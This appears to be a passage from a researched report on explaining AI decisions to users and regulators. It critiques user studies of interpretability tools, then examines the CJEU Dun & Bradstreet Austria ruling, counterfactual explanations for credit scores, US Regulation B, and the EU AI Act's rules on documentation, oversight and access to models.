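*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application, ELIA, that adds explanations in ordinary language to the output of research tools. ELIA analyses a model with 7 billion parameters in three ways. A heatmap shows how much each input word influenced each output word. A set of charts compares the prompt with known types of task, such as naming a country's capital. A circuit graph traces features from the prompt to the answer. A larger model that can read images writes each explanation from the chart and a summary of its data.

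For the prompt "The capital of France is", the explanation of the circuit graph describes early features for articles and country-related terms, then later features for geographical knowledge. The explanation is easier to read than the graph, but it would fit "Lyon" about as well as "Paris". To understand why the model produced one city rather than the other, a user would still need to know which features distinguish them.

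Eighteen computer science undergraduates used ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of its three pages. Those new to language models averaged 0.95 out of 1, those with some experience 0.98, and the most experienced 1.00. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the written explanations helped close the knowledge gap between novices and experts.

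The result does not support this conclusion. A p-value of 0.23 means that chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 23% of the time if experience made no difference, which doesn't show that experience made no difference. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.30 among 18 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is around 0.6 or higher.

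The questions were also too easy to reveal a gap between novices and more experienced students. Novices averaged 0.95 on nine questions, which means they missed about half a question each. On a test this easy, similar scores don't show that the two groups understood equally well. The small differences that did appear favoured the more experienced students.

Eidt and Feldhus did not measure the gap without ELIA's explanations either, so they can't say whether the explanations narrowed it. A comparison group that saw the same charts without the text would have helped. All the participants studied computer science, so their results are a poor guide to how most end users would do. In interviews, users often said the main circuit graph overwhelmed them, and they frequently relied on the person running the session for context.

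### Checking the text against the chart

ELIA also checks its explanations automatically. The model that wrote an explanation breaks it into separate claims. A program compares the numerical claims with the data behind the chart. The same model judges whether the more general claims are plausible, under fixed rules meant to stop it from simply approving its own text. The share of claims that passed ranged from 86.8% for one kind of heatmap to 100% for two of the charts about types of task. For the main circuit graph, 45 of 46 claims passed.

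These figures measure how well the text matches the analysis, which could itself misrepresent the model. Eidt and Feldhus also tested the circuits separately by removing the features and paths they had traced, which changed the model's output probabilities much more than removing random ones. This is evidence that the graphs contain important components, but not that the text describes them correctly.

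The checks on general claims are even weaker. One explanation of the France prompt said that high activation levels suggested the model was confident in its output. The checker approved this because late layers generally combine information to produce the answer. But a feature can be highly active even when the model gives two answers similar probabilities, so checking the claim required looking at the output probabilities. ELIA marks such claims as "verified", which could make users more likely to believe an unsupported one.

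### When to rely on an answer

A person using a chatbot has to decide whether to accept its answer and, if not, what to do next, such as looking for a source or asking again. They might accept a false answer or reject a true one. The PatchLens and ELIA studies measured knowledge, confidence and ease of use, but someone could score well on all three and still accept false answers. A user can't learn whether the Colosseum is in Rome by finding the activation that made a model say "Rome", because mechanisms inside the model produce false answers as well as true ones.

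Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, came closer to measuring decisions. They asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. For each of eight traits, such as empathy or flattery, they had found a direction b in the model's activations by subtracting its average activation when showing the opposite trait from its average when showing the trait. They then scored the user's instructions from the activation a at the last token:

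trait score = (a · b) / (length of b)

Before chatting, 42 of the participants saw these scores as a colourful wheel. The display could have helped, since participants' own predictions differed systematically from the scores on 11 of 15 measures. They expected more honesty and less flattery than the scores indicated. But those who saw the wheel revised their instructions no more often than those who did not, and their finished chatbots had similar scores. They were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

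Participants who used the wheel rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, and afterwards they trusted their chatbot more than the other group did (5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13, p = 0.042). Karny and colleagues attribute this difference to the wheel. However, the rise in trust from before to after did not differ clearly between the groups, so the final gap may partly reflect a difference in initial trust. Even if the wheel did raise trust, that would not necessarily be good, because in tests on specially written instructions, the score for making things up tracked the intended level of that trait only weakly.

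One participant had asked for truthfulness, but the wheel showed that honesty was not a priority, and the chatbot then gave false information. A user who took that warning seriously could have checked the answer or changed the instructions.

Other experiments have measured reliance after teaching people how language models work in general. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school students eight puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. Nineteen students had first read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. They reported a better understanding of how it works than the control group did. They accepted 48.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the correct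 advice, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference.

To apply Harding and colleagues' measure of goodness to these figures, suppose a student gains 1 point for accepting correct advice, loses 1 for accepting wrong advice, and gets 0 for rejecting either. The average is then 0.07 points per puzzle with the text and 0.125 without it, so the text has a goodness of about −0.05. It would become useful if the penalty for accepting wrong advice were more than about 2.5 points, and even that assumes the small drop in accepting wrong advice was real. The text seems to have made students more suspicious in general, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

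Practice may matter more than knowledge of the mechanism. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15. Some had attended a two-hour workshop that explained how language models work and fail, and gave them practice in judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot for science problems, sometimes with a suggested prompt that left out important information. When workshop pupils accepted such a prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and averaged 11.38 out of 20 on the problems, compared with 10.29.

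Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, so the groups may have differed from the start. The workshop also combined explanation with practice, so the study cannot separate their effects. Pupils' self-reported abilities and views of AI had almost no correlation with their scores on the problems. This is a reason for caution about the PatchLens item on explaining a response, which also relied on self-assessment.

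Some displays can discourage people from checking a model's answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking how uncertain a model was about each token made people agree with it more, without making them better at spotting errors. Marking uncertainty about the relations in an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. PatchLens shades its cells by probability, so it would be worth testing whether its users make similar mistakes. Written explanations may have a similar risk. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding machine-written text to charts of a model's decisions raised people's ratings of their own understanding and trust, but these ratings don't measure whether they trusted the right decisions.

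People checking facts may find sources more useful than any explanation of the model. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 online workers judged claims with the help of an AI system and could open the documents it had used. They overwhelmingly rated the documents as the most useful information, whether or not they had seen an explanation and whether or not the system's advice was correct.

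None of these experiments gave people a mechanistic account of a particular answer and then recorded whether they accepted the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a method that could be adapted for this. Participants who can follow an explanation but can't check the answer themselves judge whether the answer is correct. The method also uses questions the model often gets wrong, because people who trust every answer will seem to have good judgement if the model is nearly always right. To test PatchLens or ELIA this way, researchers could give one group the grid or circuit graph, another the source documents and a third only the answer, then compare how often each group accepts true and false answers.

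## A refused phone contract: what a person affected by a decision is owed

When a company turns someone down after an automated check, they can accept the decision, change something and apply again, or contest it, whereas someone who distrusts a chatbot's answer can ignore it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what explanation a person turned down in this way can demand.

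### A contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract for €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her finances as too weak.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to this information when a purely automated decision significantly affects them. Dun & Bradstreet produced CK's score, and another company refused her the contract. But according to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court had held in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

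Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. It cited trade secrets and refused to tell her more. In 2019 an Austrian court found that she could not understand from this information how the company had arrived at the score. The company still told her nothing more, and the city council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had done enough.

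CK challenged the council in a second court, which noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit, even though she had failed the credit check for a contract costing €10 a month. If both were true, the explanation was not only vague but, worse, unfaithful, and CK could not have discovered this by reading it more carefully.

An expert appointed by the second court thought that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose at least four things:

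- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

He or she also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the rule. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure, and what should happen if the material contained trade secrets.

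### Why a formula would not have been enough

The Court of Justice of the European Union began with the word "meaningful" in the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use a word for "useful" instead, the Romanian version uses one for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the information, which is mainly to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. They can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision, so the Court concluded that the GDPR gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result.

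The expert's list was too long and too technical for that purpose. The Court held that a company does not meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The toy network's list of twenty weights was likewise too long and too technical.

The company must instead explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a way that shows the person which of her data it used. Because of the word "actually", the law requires the explanation to be faithful to the procedure used. If the check run on CK differed from the equally weighted one Dun & Bradstreet had described to her, the company would have to explain the difference.

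The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The judges offered this as one acceptable answer for credit profiles of this kind and did not require it for every automated decision.

The Court held that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, and the Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception.

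German courts have since faced the same argument. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026) describes four cases about how much SCHUFA must reveal about the origin of its scores. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the court rejected SCHUFA's general appeal to secrecy and sent the four cases back to a court in Dresden. It also held that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data, which is more than a single counterfactual would provide.

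### How to find a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), eight years before the judgment. They thought the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, a view the Court has now rejected, but they wanted companies to give counterfactuals anyway. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. She can use this information without knowing how the bank's model works internally.

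Many changes to an applicant's data might reverse a decision, so Wachter and colleagues look for a small one. They search for altered data x′ that solve this problem:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, and y′ is the score she needs. The first term is large when the altered data's score is far from the target. The second, d, measures how far the altered data are from her own. In practice, the search starts with a low value of λ and raises it until the score is close enough to the target. Unlike training, this search keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the data.

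The result depends heavily on how d measures distance, since years and pounds have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each factor by that factor's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between people's values and the middle value, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all factors of |x − x′| / MAD

They tested several distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With a plain squared distance, the search raised the student's grade average to 8.4, which is impossible. With the MAD version, it left the grades unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9. The MAD version tends to change only a few factors, so its explanations are selective, which Miller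 found people prefer.

### Three true answers to one refusal

Suppose a phone company scores applicants with this rule and accepts anyone who reaches 20:

score = 2 × years at address + 0.5 × income in thousands − 10 × missed payments

An applicant has lived at her address for 3 years, earns 30 thousand and has missed 1 payment. Her score is 6 + 15 − 10 = 11, so the company refuses her. Any one of three changes would have got her the contract.

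| Change | New score | Can she act on it? | Can she contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment instead of 1 | 21 | No, if she did miss the payment | Yes, if the record is wrong |
| Income of 48 thousand instead of 30 | 20 | Perhaps, with a much better job | Yes, if the company has an old figure |
| 7.5 years at the address instead of 3 | 20 | Only by waiting four and a half years | Yes, if the date is wrong |

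All three answers are equally true and have the same foil, acceptance, so the choice between them has to depend on what the applicant can do, as Alice's choice did in the house fire. If she paid the bill on time and someone recorded it wrongly, she can use the first answer to reverse the decision with one letter. If she did miss the payment, she learns from that answer only what she should have done, and the answer about income is more useful.

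Each change is sufficient, but none is necessary. She would also pass with 5 years at the address and an income of 40 thousand, because 10 + 20 − 10 is 20. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats sufficient and necessary reasons as the two basic forms of counterfactual explanation, and finds that nearly all existing methods give sufficient ones. An applicant who reads "you would have passed with an income of 48 thousand" could easily think she needs 48 thousand.

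The advice also assumes that she can change one thing while everything else stays the same. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that real actions often change several factors at once. If the applicant moves to another city for a job that pays 48 thousand, her years at the address fall to zero. She then scores 24 − 10 = 14 and still fails, even though she did what the explanation suggested. To pass straight after moving, she would need 60 thousand.

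A counterfactual mainly helps someone contest a decision by narrowing the search for errors. Wachter and colleagues note that a company may hold tens of thousands of items of data about a person, and that the GDPR's right to correct mistakes doesn't require the company to disclose which items influenced a decision. They also note that the value of any explanation depends on how the company handles complaints. If an employee ignores the algorithm and decides afresh, an explanation of the original score may be informative but won't affect the outcome.

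### Who chooses the answer

Barocas and colleagues object that a partial explanation gives power to whoever selects it. The phone company could cite the applicant's income and omit a payment record that she might dispute. A lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan, which earns the lender more, when she would accept only a low rate and might need to make quite different changes to get one.

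Even an honest company has to make choices that affect the answer. Three hypothetical companies use the same scoring rule but have different applicants, so the typical spread of each factor (its MAD) differs between companies. The table gives the distance from the applicant's real data to each of the three counterfactuals.

| MAD of years, income and missed payments | No missed payment | Income of 48 thousand | 7.5 years at address |
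|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, 12 thousand, 1 payment | **1** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 years, 24 thousand, 1 payment | 1 | **0.75** | 1.5 |
| 6 years, 12 thousand, 1 payment | 1 | 1.5 | **0.75** |

If each company reports only the closest counterfactual, the same applicant will hear three different reasons for the same score under the same rule. The distances also don't reflect how hard each change would be for her.

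One remedy, which Wachter and colleagues recommend, is to give her several counterfactuals and let her choose. But Barocas and colleagues warn that this may eventually reveal the model. From the second and third answers, a competitor could work out that 4.5 years at an address count the same as 18 thousand of income, so each year counts the same as 4 thousand. Companies that want to protect their models will therefore prefer to give few answers. Under the 2025 judgment, a European company can still raise this concern, but an authority or court makes the final decision. With three factors, one counterfactual for each seems a fair minimum. With hundreds of factors, someone would still have to choose which counterfactuals to give.

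### When the model changes

The applicant might spend two years raising her income to 48 thousand, only to find that the company now requires a score of 22. Lenders routinely retrain their models, and the advice itself can prompt retraining. If many people follow it, the company may update its model on their data and start rejecting applicants whom the old model would have accepted. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calls advice "performatively valid" only if it still works after such an update.

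Wachter and colleagues reply that a company could keep using the old model for people who received advice based on it, or promise in a contract to accept anyone who makes the stated change within a certain time. Either would solve the applicant's problem, but the company would bear the risk.

Computer scientists have more often tried to make the advice itself more cautious, by recommending changes that would satisfy most of the models the company might adopt next. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) found two drawbacks to this. On each of 36 datasets, they trained a model, advised the people it rejected, assumed they followed the advice, and then trained new models. Advice that worked more often under the new models tended to push people towards the profile of the typical successful applicant. It also tended to widen the gap between groups in how much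 people had to change, with minority groups having to change more.

Ganesh and colleagues think that lenders should share the effort. Developers can usually train many models that are about equally accurate, so a lender could choose one that honours its earlier advice. If a random new model would accept a particular person with probability p, then the chance that at least one of k independent models would accept her is:

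1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5 and three models, this comes to 0.875. The guarantee applies to one person at a time, but a lender has to use one model for everyone, and a model that preserves one applicant's advice may not preserve another's. In the experiments, choosing the best of 10 or 100 models preserved more of the advice overall, but not always all of it. It helped most where the advice already had a moderate chance of surviving.

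### Whether the rule was fair

A counterfactual does not show whether the rule behind a decision is justified. The applicant learns that she would have got the contract without the missed payment, but not whether a missed payment should lower her score by 10 points, or whether the number of years someone has lived at an address helps predict whether they will pay a phone bill. She could not learn this from the complete formula either. She would need evidence of how often people with records like hers fail to pay, and of how the rule affects different groups.

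Sometimes a counterfactual exposes a problem. In the law school test, counterfactuals showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The search could change a student's race as well as their grades. For the two black students in the published examples, the smallest change that produced an average prediction raised their exam score and changed their race to white. For the three white students, it changed only their exam score.

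However, a company that wants to give helpful advice will tell its program not to suggest changes that nobody can make, and race would then disappear from the explanation. Barocas and colleagues fear that people may come to think the decision depended on things they control when it largely depended on race. The program should therefore keep fixed whatever the applicant can't change when it searches for advice, and vary exactly those things when it searches for evidence of discrimination. An applicant who receives only advice can't conclude that race played no part just because the advice doesn't mention it.

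### The right in the EU AI Act

The GDPR right covers purely automated decisions, while Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. Article 86 applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must provide this explanation, so someone in CK's position might have a claim against the phone operator as well as the scoring company.

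Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), but in late 2026 it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), most of the Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, just after the EU published amendments postponing the main high-risk rules. The amendments leave Article 86 unchanged and outside the postponed sections (Council of the European Union, 2026). However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify these uses as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A court could hold that the right already exists because the Act already lists these uses, or that no system legally counts as high-risk before that date.

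Under the amendments, the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. For a private credit score that is already on the market, the GDPR is therefore the safer basis for a claim. Regulators enforce it. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records a fine imposed partly because Uber gave people too little information about profiling.

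### Principal reasons in US credit law

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for much longer, whether or not a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific principal reasons. These must be the actual reasons for the refusal, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. Barocas and colleagues report that in practice lenders give no more than four, in phrases such as "length of employment" or "no credit file".

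The principal reason for a refusal is not necessarily the easiest thing to change. The official guidance on Regulation B suggests two ways to identify a principal reason. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The table applies both methods to the earlier example, using invented averages.

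| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years at address | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Income | 15 | 16 | 20 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −8 | −2 |
| Total | 11 | 20 | 24 |

Her main reason under the first method, which uses people who barely passed as the foil, is her years at the address, where she falls 6 points short. If the foil is applicants in general, as in the second method, the main reason is the missed payment, where she falls 8 points short. It is unclear whether lenders follow either method. The notice could also list only "length of residence", without stating that hers was too short or how long would have been enough.

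This makes the notice less useful than a counterfactual for deciding what to do next. But it may be more useful for contesting the decision, because it should tell the applicant what counted most against her, even if she can't change it. An applicant who learns that she was refused because of her short residence can ask why that should matter to a lender.

The duty to give reasons survived a major revision of Regulation B in 2026. The revising rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), was issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and took effect on 21 July. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists its subjects as disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes. A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another without using group membership, and the new rule states that the Act creates no liability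 for this. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) condemns the change on behalf of consumers. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) warns lenders that individuals may still try to bring disparate impact claims directly under the Act.

Lenders still cannot legally discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other factors that Greenberg Traurig (2026) lists. Because claims about unequal effects are harder to win, applicants have more reason to look for proof that a lender used one of these factors.

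### When the inside of the model matters

The formula is already a complete mechanistic account of the phone company's rule, but the three counterfactuals are more useful to the applicant. If the scorer were a neural network, the company could still find counterfactuals by running it on altered data, without knowing how it works inside. A description of its features and circuits would be of little use to an applicant who wants to correct her record or apply again.

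She may need them if she suspects that the company used a forbidden factor. If that factor is one of the inputs, an expert can change it and run the model again, as Wachter and colleagues did with race. The case is harder if the network never receives an applicant's sex but can infer it from other data. Suppose it gives Anna 3 points fewer than Andreas, although their applications differ only in the first name. This shows that the name affects the score but not why, and the company might reply that the network uses the name as a clue to age.

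A mechanistic investigation could test that reply. Researchers would look for features that represent sex and age, then patch each one separately from Andreas's run into Anna's. If patching the sex feature raises her score by 3 points and patching the age feature does nothing, they have evidence that the network marked Anna down because it inferred she was a woman. Jacovi and colleagues took a similar approach when they removed gender information from a model that labels professions.

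One pair of applications would not be enough, because a feature that researchers have labelled "sex" may carry other information too, and a patch can change a score through a route that the network doesn't normally use. The experts would have to repeat the test on many applications and compare the results with those from changing only the names. They would also need legal arguments because, as Wachter and colleagues point out, showing the influence of a protected factor does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. A court might have to decide whether a model that infers someone's sex has "used" it.

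CK suspected that the explanation did not match the real check, and an expert could usually test that without examining the inside of the model. If a company says that it weights its factors equally, for example, the expert can change each factor by a comparable amount and see whether the score changes equally. Internal tests become worthwhile when the dispute is about what the model infers from its inputs, as with Anna's name.

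CK could not have run any of these tests, because she had no access to the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union has laid down a procedure for trade secrets that may offer a way round this. A company that claims secrecy has to show the protected material to an authority or court, which could ask an expert to examine it. The expert would need the technical detail, but a sentence or two on what had counted against her in the model would be enough for CK.

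## The EU AI Act: what regulators and operators must be able to see

Article 86 of the EU AI Act will help a person who asks about one decision. Most of the Act's other rules on information serve people who run a system, supervise it or check that it complies with the law, and their questions cover many decisions. The information comes mainly from the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which other companies often build into their own products.

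| Provision | Who receives the information | What they must be able to do | Access to internal mechanisms | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The deployer | Interpret the output and use it appropriately | Not required | Does not apply yet |
| Article 14 | The people who oversee the system for the deployer | Notice faults, interpret the output correctly, overrule or stop the system | Not required | Does not apply yet |
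| Annex IV | National authorities, and the independent bodies that assess some products before sale | Judge whether the system complies | A description of the design, but not of what the network has learned | Does not apply yet |
| Article 92 | The European Commission's AI Office and outside experts | Check a general-purpose model's provider, or investigate large-scale risks | The Commission can demand it | Applies |

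### Instructions, oversight and documentation

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that the deployer can understand. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, what might make it less accurate and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. They must also describe any features of the system that help to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system produces only a credit score may therefore have little to write about such features, though it must still enable the deployer to interpret the score. The provider might say that about 5 in 100 applicants who score 20 fail to pay their bills. A phone company could act on that without knowing how the system calculates the score.

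Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it is in use. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), their job is to limit the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, record keeping and robustness. The system must enable them to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". Those tools could include mechanistic ones, but the article doesn't require providers to supply any particular kind.

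An overseer faces a contrastive question, whether to accept an output rather than overrule it. Article 14 also expects overseers to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, but awareness may not be enough. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's limits rejected more of its correct advice, without clearly rejecting more of its wrong advice.

The technical documentation, by contrast, is written for authorities. It must demonstrate that the system complies and give them what they need to check this. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept this requirement when it amended the Act. The contents listed in Annex IV include the system's general logic, the main design choices, how its software components fit together, signed test reports, and the system's accuracy for the groups on whom the deployer will use it.

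This comes closer to a mechanistic account, but a provider could describe a network's design without knowing what the network has learned. For example, the toy network that recognises spiders has three inputs, three middle units and two scores, but that description does not show that legs matter and eyes do not. Annex IV also asks for "the relevance of the different parameters". Engineers often call a network's weights its parameters, so a literal reading would require an account of what billions of weights do, which nobody could write. The drafters more likely meant the main factors or settings, but the text does not make this clear.

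Authorities can ask for more than the documentation. Article 74, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets them see a high-risk system's source code if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and documents have proved insufficient. But source code typically specifies only how the network does its calculations, and whether it relies on legs or eyes depends on the weights. The Digital Omnibus on AI also allows the AI Office to order companies to provide access to their systems and explanations of them. This power covers most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. The amendment doesn't define what counts as an explanation.

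### Looking inside a general-purpose model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has already requested is not enough to show whether the provider complies. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts, demand access to the model, and fine a provider that refuses.

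*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access the European Commission may request, including access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. The Commission may also ask "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". If "system state" includes activations, this is the access required for activation patching. The regulation lists source code and weights separately, which suggests that a right to see source code alone, as in Article 74, may not cover weights.

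The Commission can require as much access as the provider's own employees have, and it can make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Providers would then find it harder to learn which tests the evaluators ran and prepare a model for those tests. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand the weights unless access to them suited that purpose.

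### What applies now

The documentation rules and Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the change mainly to delays in preparing the technical standards companies would use to comply and in setting up the national authorities that would check compliance.

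The exemption for systems already on the market also covers later copies. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a credit scorer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, until it changes the design significantly.

General-purpose models are on a different timetable. Providers of the most advanced ones have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. So in December 2026, an expert working for the Commission may be able to examine the activations of the model behind a chatbot, but a phone operator can't yet use Article 13 to demand clear instructions for a credit scorer.

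### Two foils for one error rate

A regulator's question can have more than one foil, and the answers may lead to different remedies. Suppose the phone company in the previous section tests its scoring rule on 2,000 past customers who paid every bill, half of them under 30. The rule, which rewards income and years at the same address, would have refused 300 of the younger customers and 100 of the older ones. All 400 refusals are mistakes, so the error rate is 30% for younger customers and 10% for older ones.

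The regulator may ask why the error rate is 30% for younger customers rather than 10%, as it is for older customers. The company used the same rule for both groups, so the rule alone cannot explain the difference. The explanation has to include a difference between the customers themselves, perhaps that younger people have spent less time at their current address.

But the regulator may also ask why this system has an error rate of 30% for younger customers rather than the lower rate of a compliant system. This comparison holds the customers fixed, so the answer has to cite the rule, which gives so many points for staying at one address. In Lipton's famine example, too, each foil had a different explanation. A company that wants to keep its rule will prefer the explanation that cites differences between customers.

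The company could test the second answer by running the same 2,000 customers through a rule that ignores addresses and has a lower pass mark. If the new rule refused 120 younger and 100 older customers, the gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 2. It would also have to test the rule on people who did not pay, because a rule that accepted everyone would never refuse a good customer.

Nobody could find this gap by examining one refusal. A customer who earns 30 thousand and has lived at her address for a year scores 17 when she needs 20, and a correct counterfactual would tell her that two and a half years there would have been enough. A 60-year-old with the same data would be told the same. A handful of cases would not be enough either. With 20 people in each group and the same error rates, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −4 to 44 percentage points, so there might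 be no gap. With 1,000 in each group, it would run from about 17 to 23.

The regulator also has to look beyond the scoring rule. Suppose employees review every refusal and reverse half of those for older customers but only a tenth of those for younger ones. The final error rates are then 5% and 27%, so the younger group's rate rises from three times the older group's to more than five times. A complete account of how the scorer works would not include the employees' decisions.

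The second foil, a compliant system, is still poorly defined. Article 13 and Annex IV require companies to report accuracy for different groups, but neither sets a maximum difference between them. The delayed standards may supply part of the definition. Until they do, a regulator can more easily measure the difference in accuracy between two groups than determine how far a system falls short of the law.

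### Eight experts on what the Act asks for

People who have to apply the Act complain about this vagueness. For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight people with at least five years' experience in law, policy or AI development. Several said that the Act doesn't explain what counts as transparent or compliant. Some feared that companies would therefore produce superficial explanations just to satisfy the rules.

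The experts largely agreed that an explanation has to suit its audience. A consultant on regulatory technology said, "Every stakeholder understands explainability differently." The head of an AI training company thought common tools such as SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs, were too technical for most end users. Others said few companies employ people who can use them properly.

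Two of the experts thought that making a system more interpretable makes it less accurate. This can happen when a company replaces a neural network with a simpler model. Mechanistic research need not reduce accuracy, because it can study an existing network without changing its outputs. None of the published answers discusses mechanistic methods.

The experts wanted industry-specific rules, research into what users need, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test a system under an authority's supervision. The 2026 amendments require every EU country to have at least one sandbox running by August 2027. An industry-specific rule could also define the missing foil, for example by setting the largest gap in wrongful refusals that a credit scorer may have.

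Eight interviews can show what kinds of problem exist, but not how common they are. Dhaini and colleagues approached 50 people, and those who agreed to talk may have had stronger opinions than the rest. Seven of the eight worked in the private sector, so the study gives little evidence of what an inspector would want to see. The interview guide described Article 13 as ensuring that a system's operation and outputs are explainable to the relevant people, but the article requires only enough transparency to interpret the output. Some of the difficulty the experts expected may come from the guide's stronger reading.

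### Mechanistic evidence as proof of compliance

None of the provisions in the table makes a company submit a mechanistic account, and none prevents it from doing so. The case for using such evidence starts from a limit of testing. Suppose a system fails on one input in 100,000, and an authority tries 10,000 inputs at random. The chance that it never sees the failure is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

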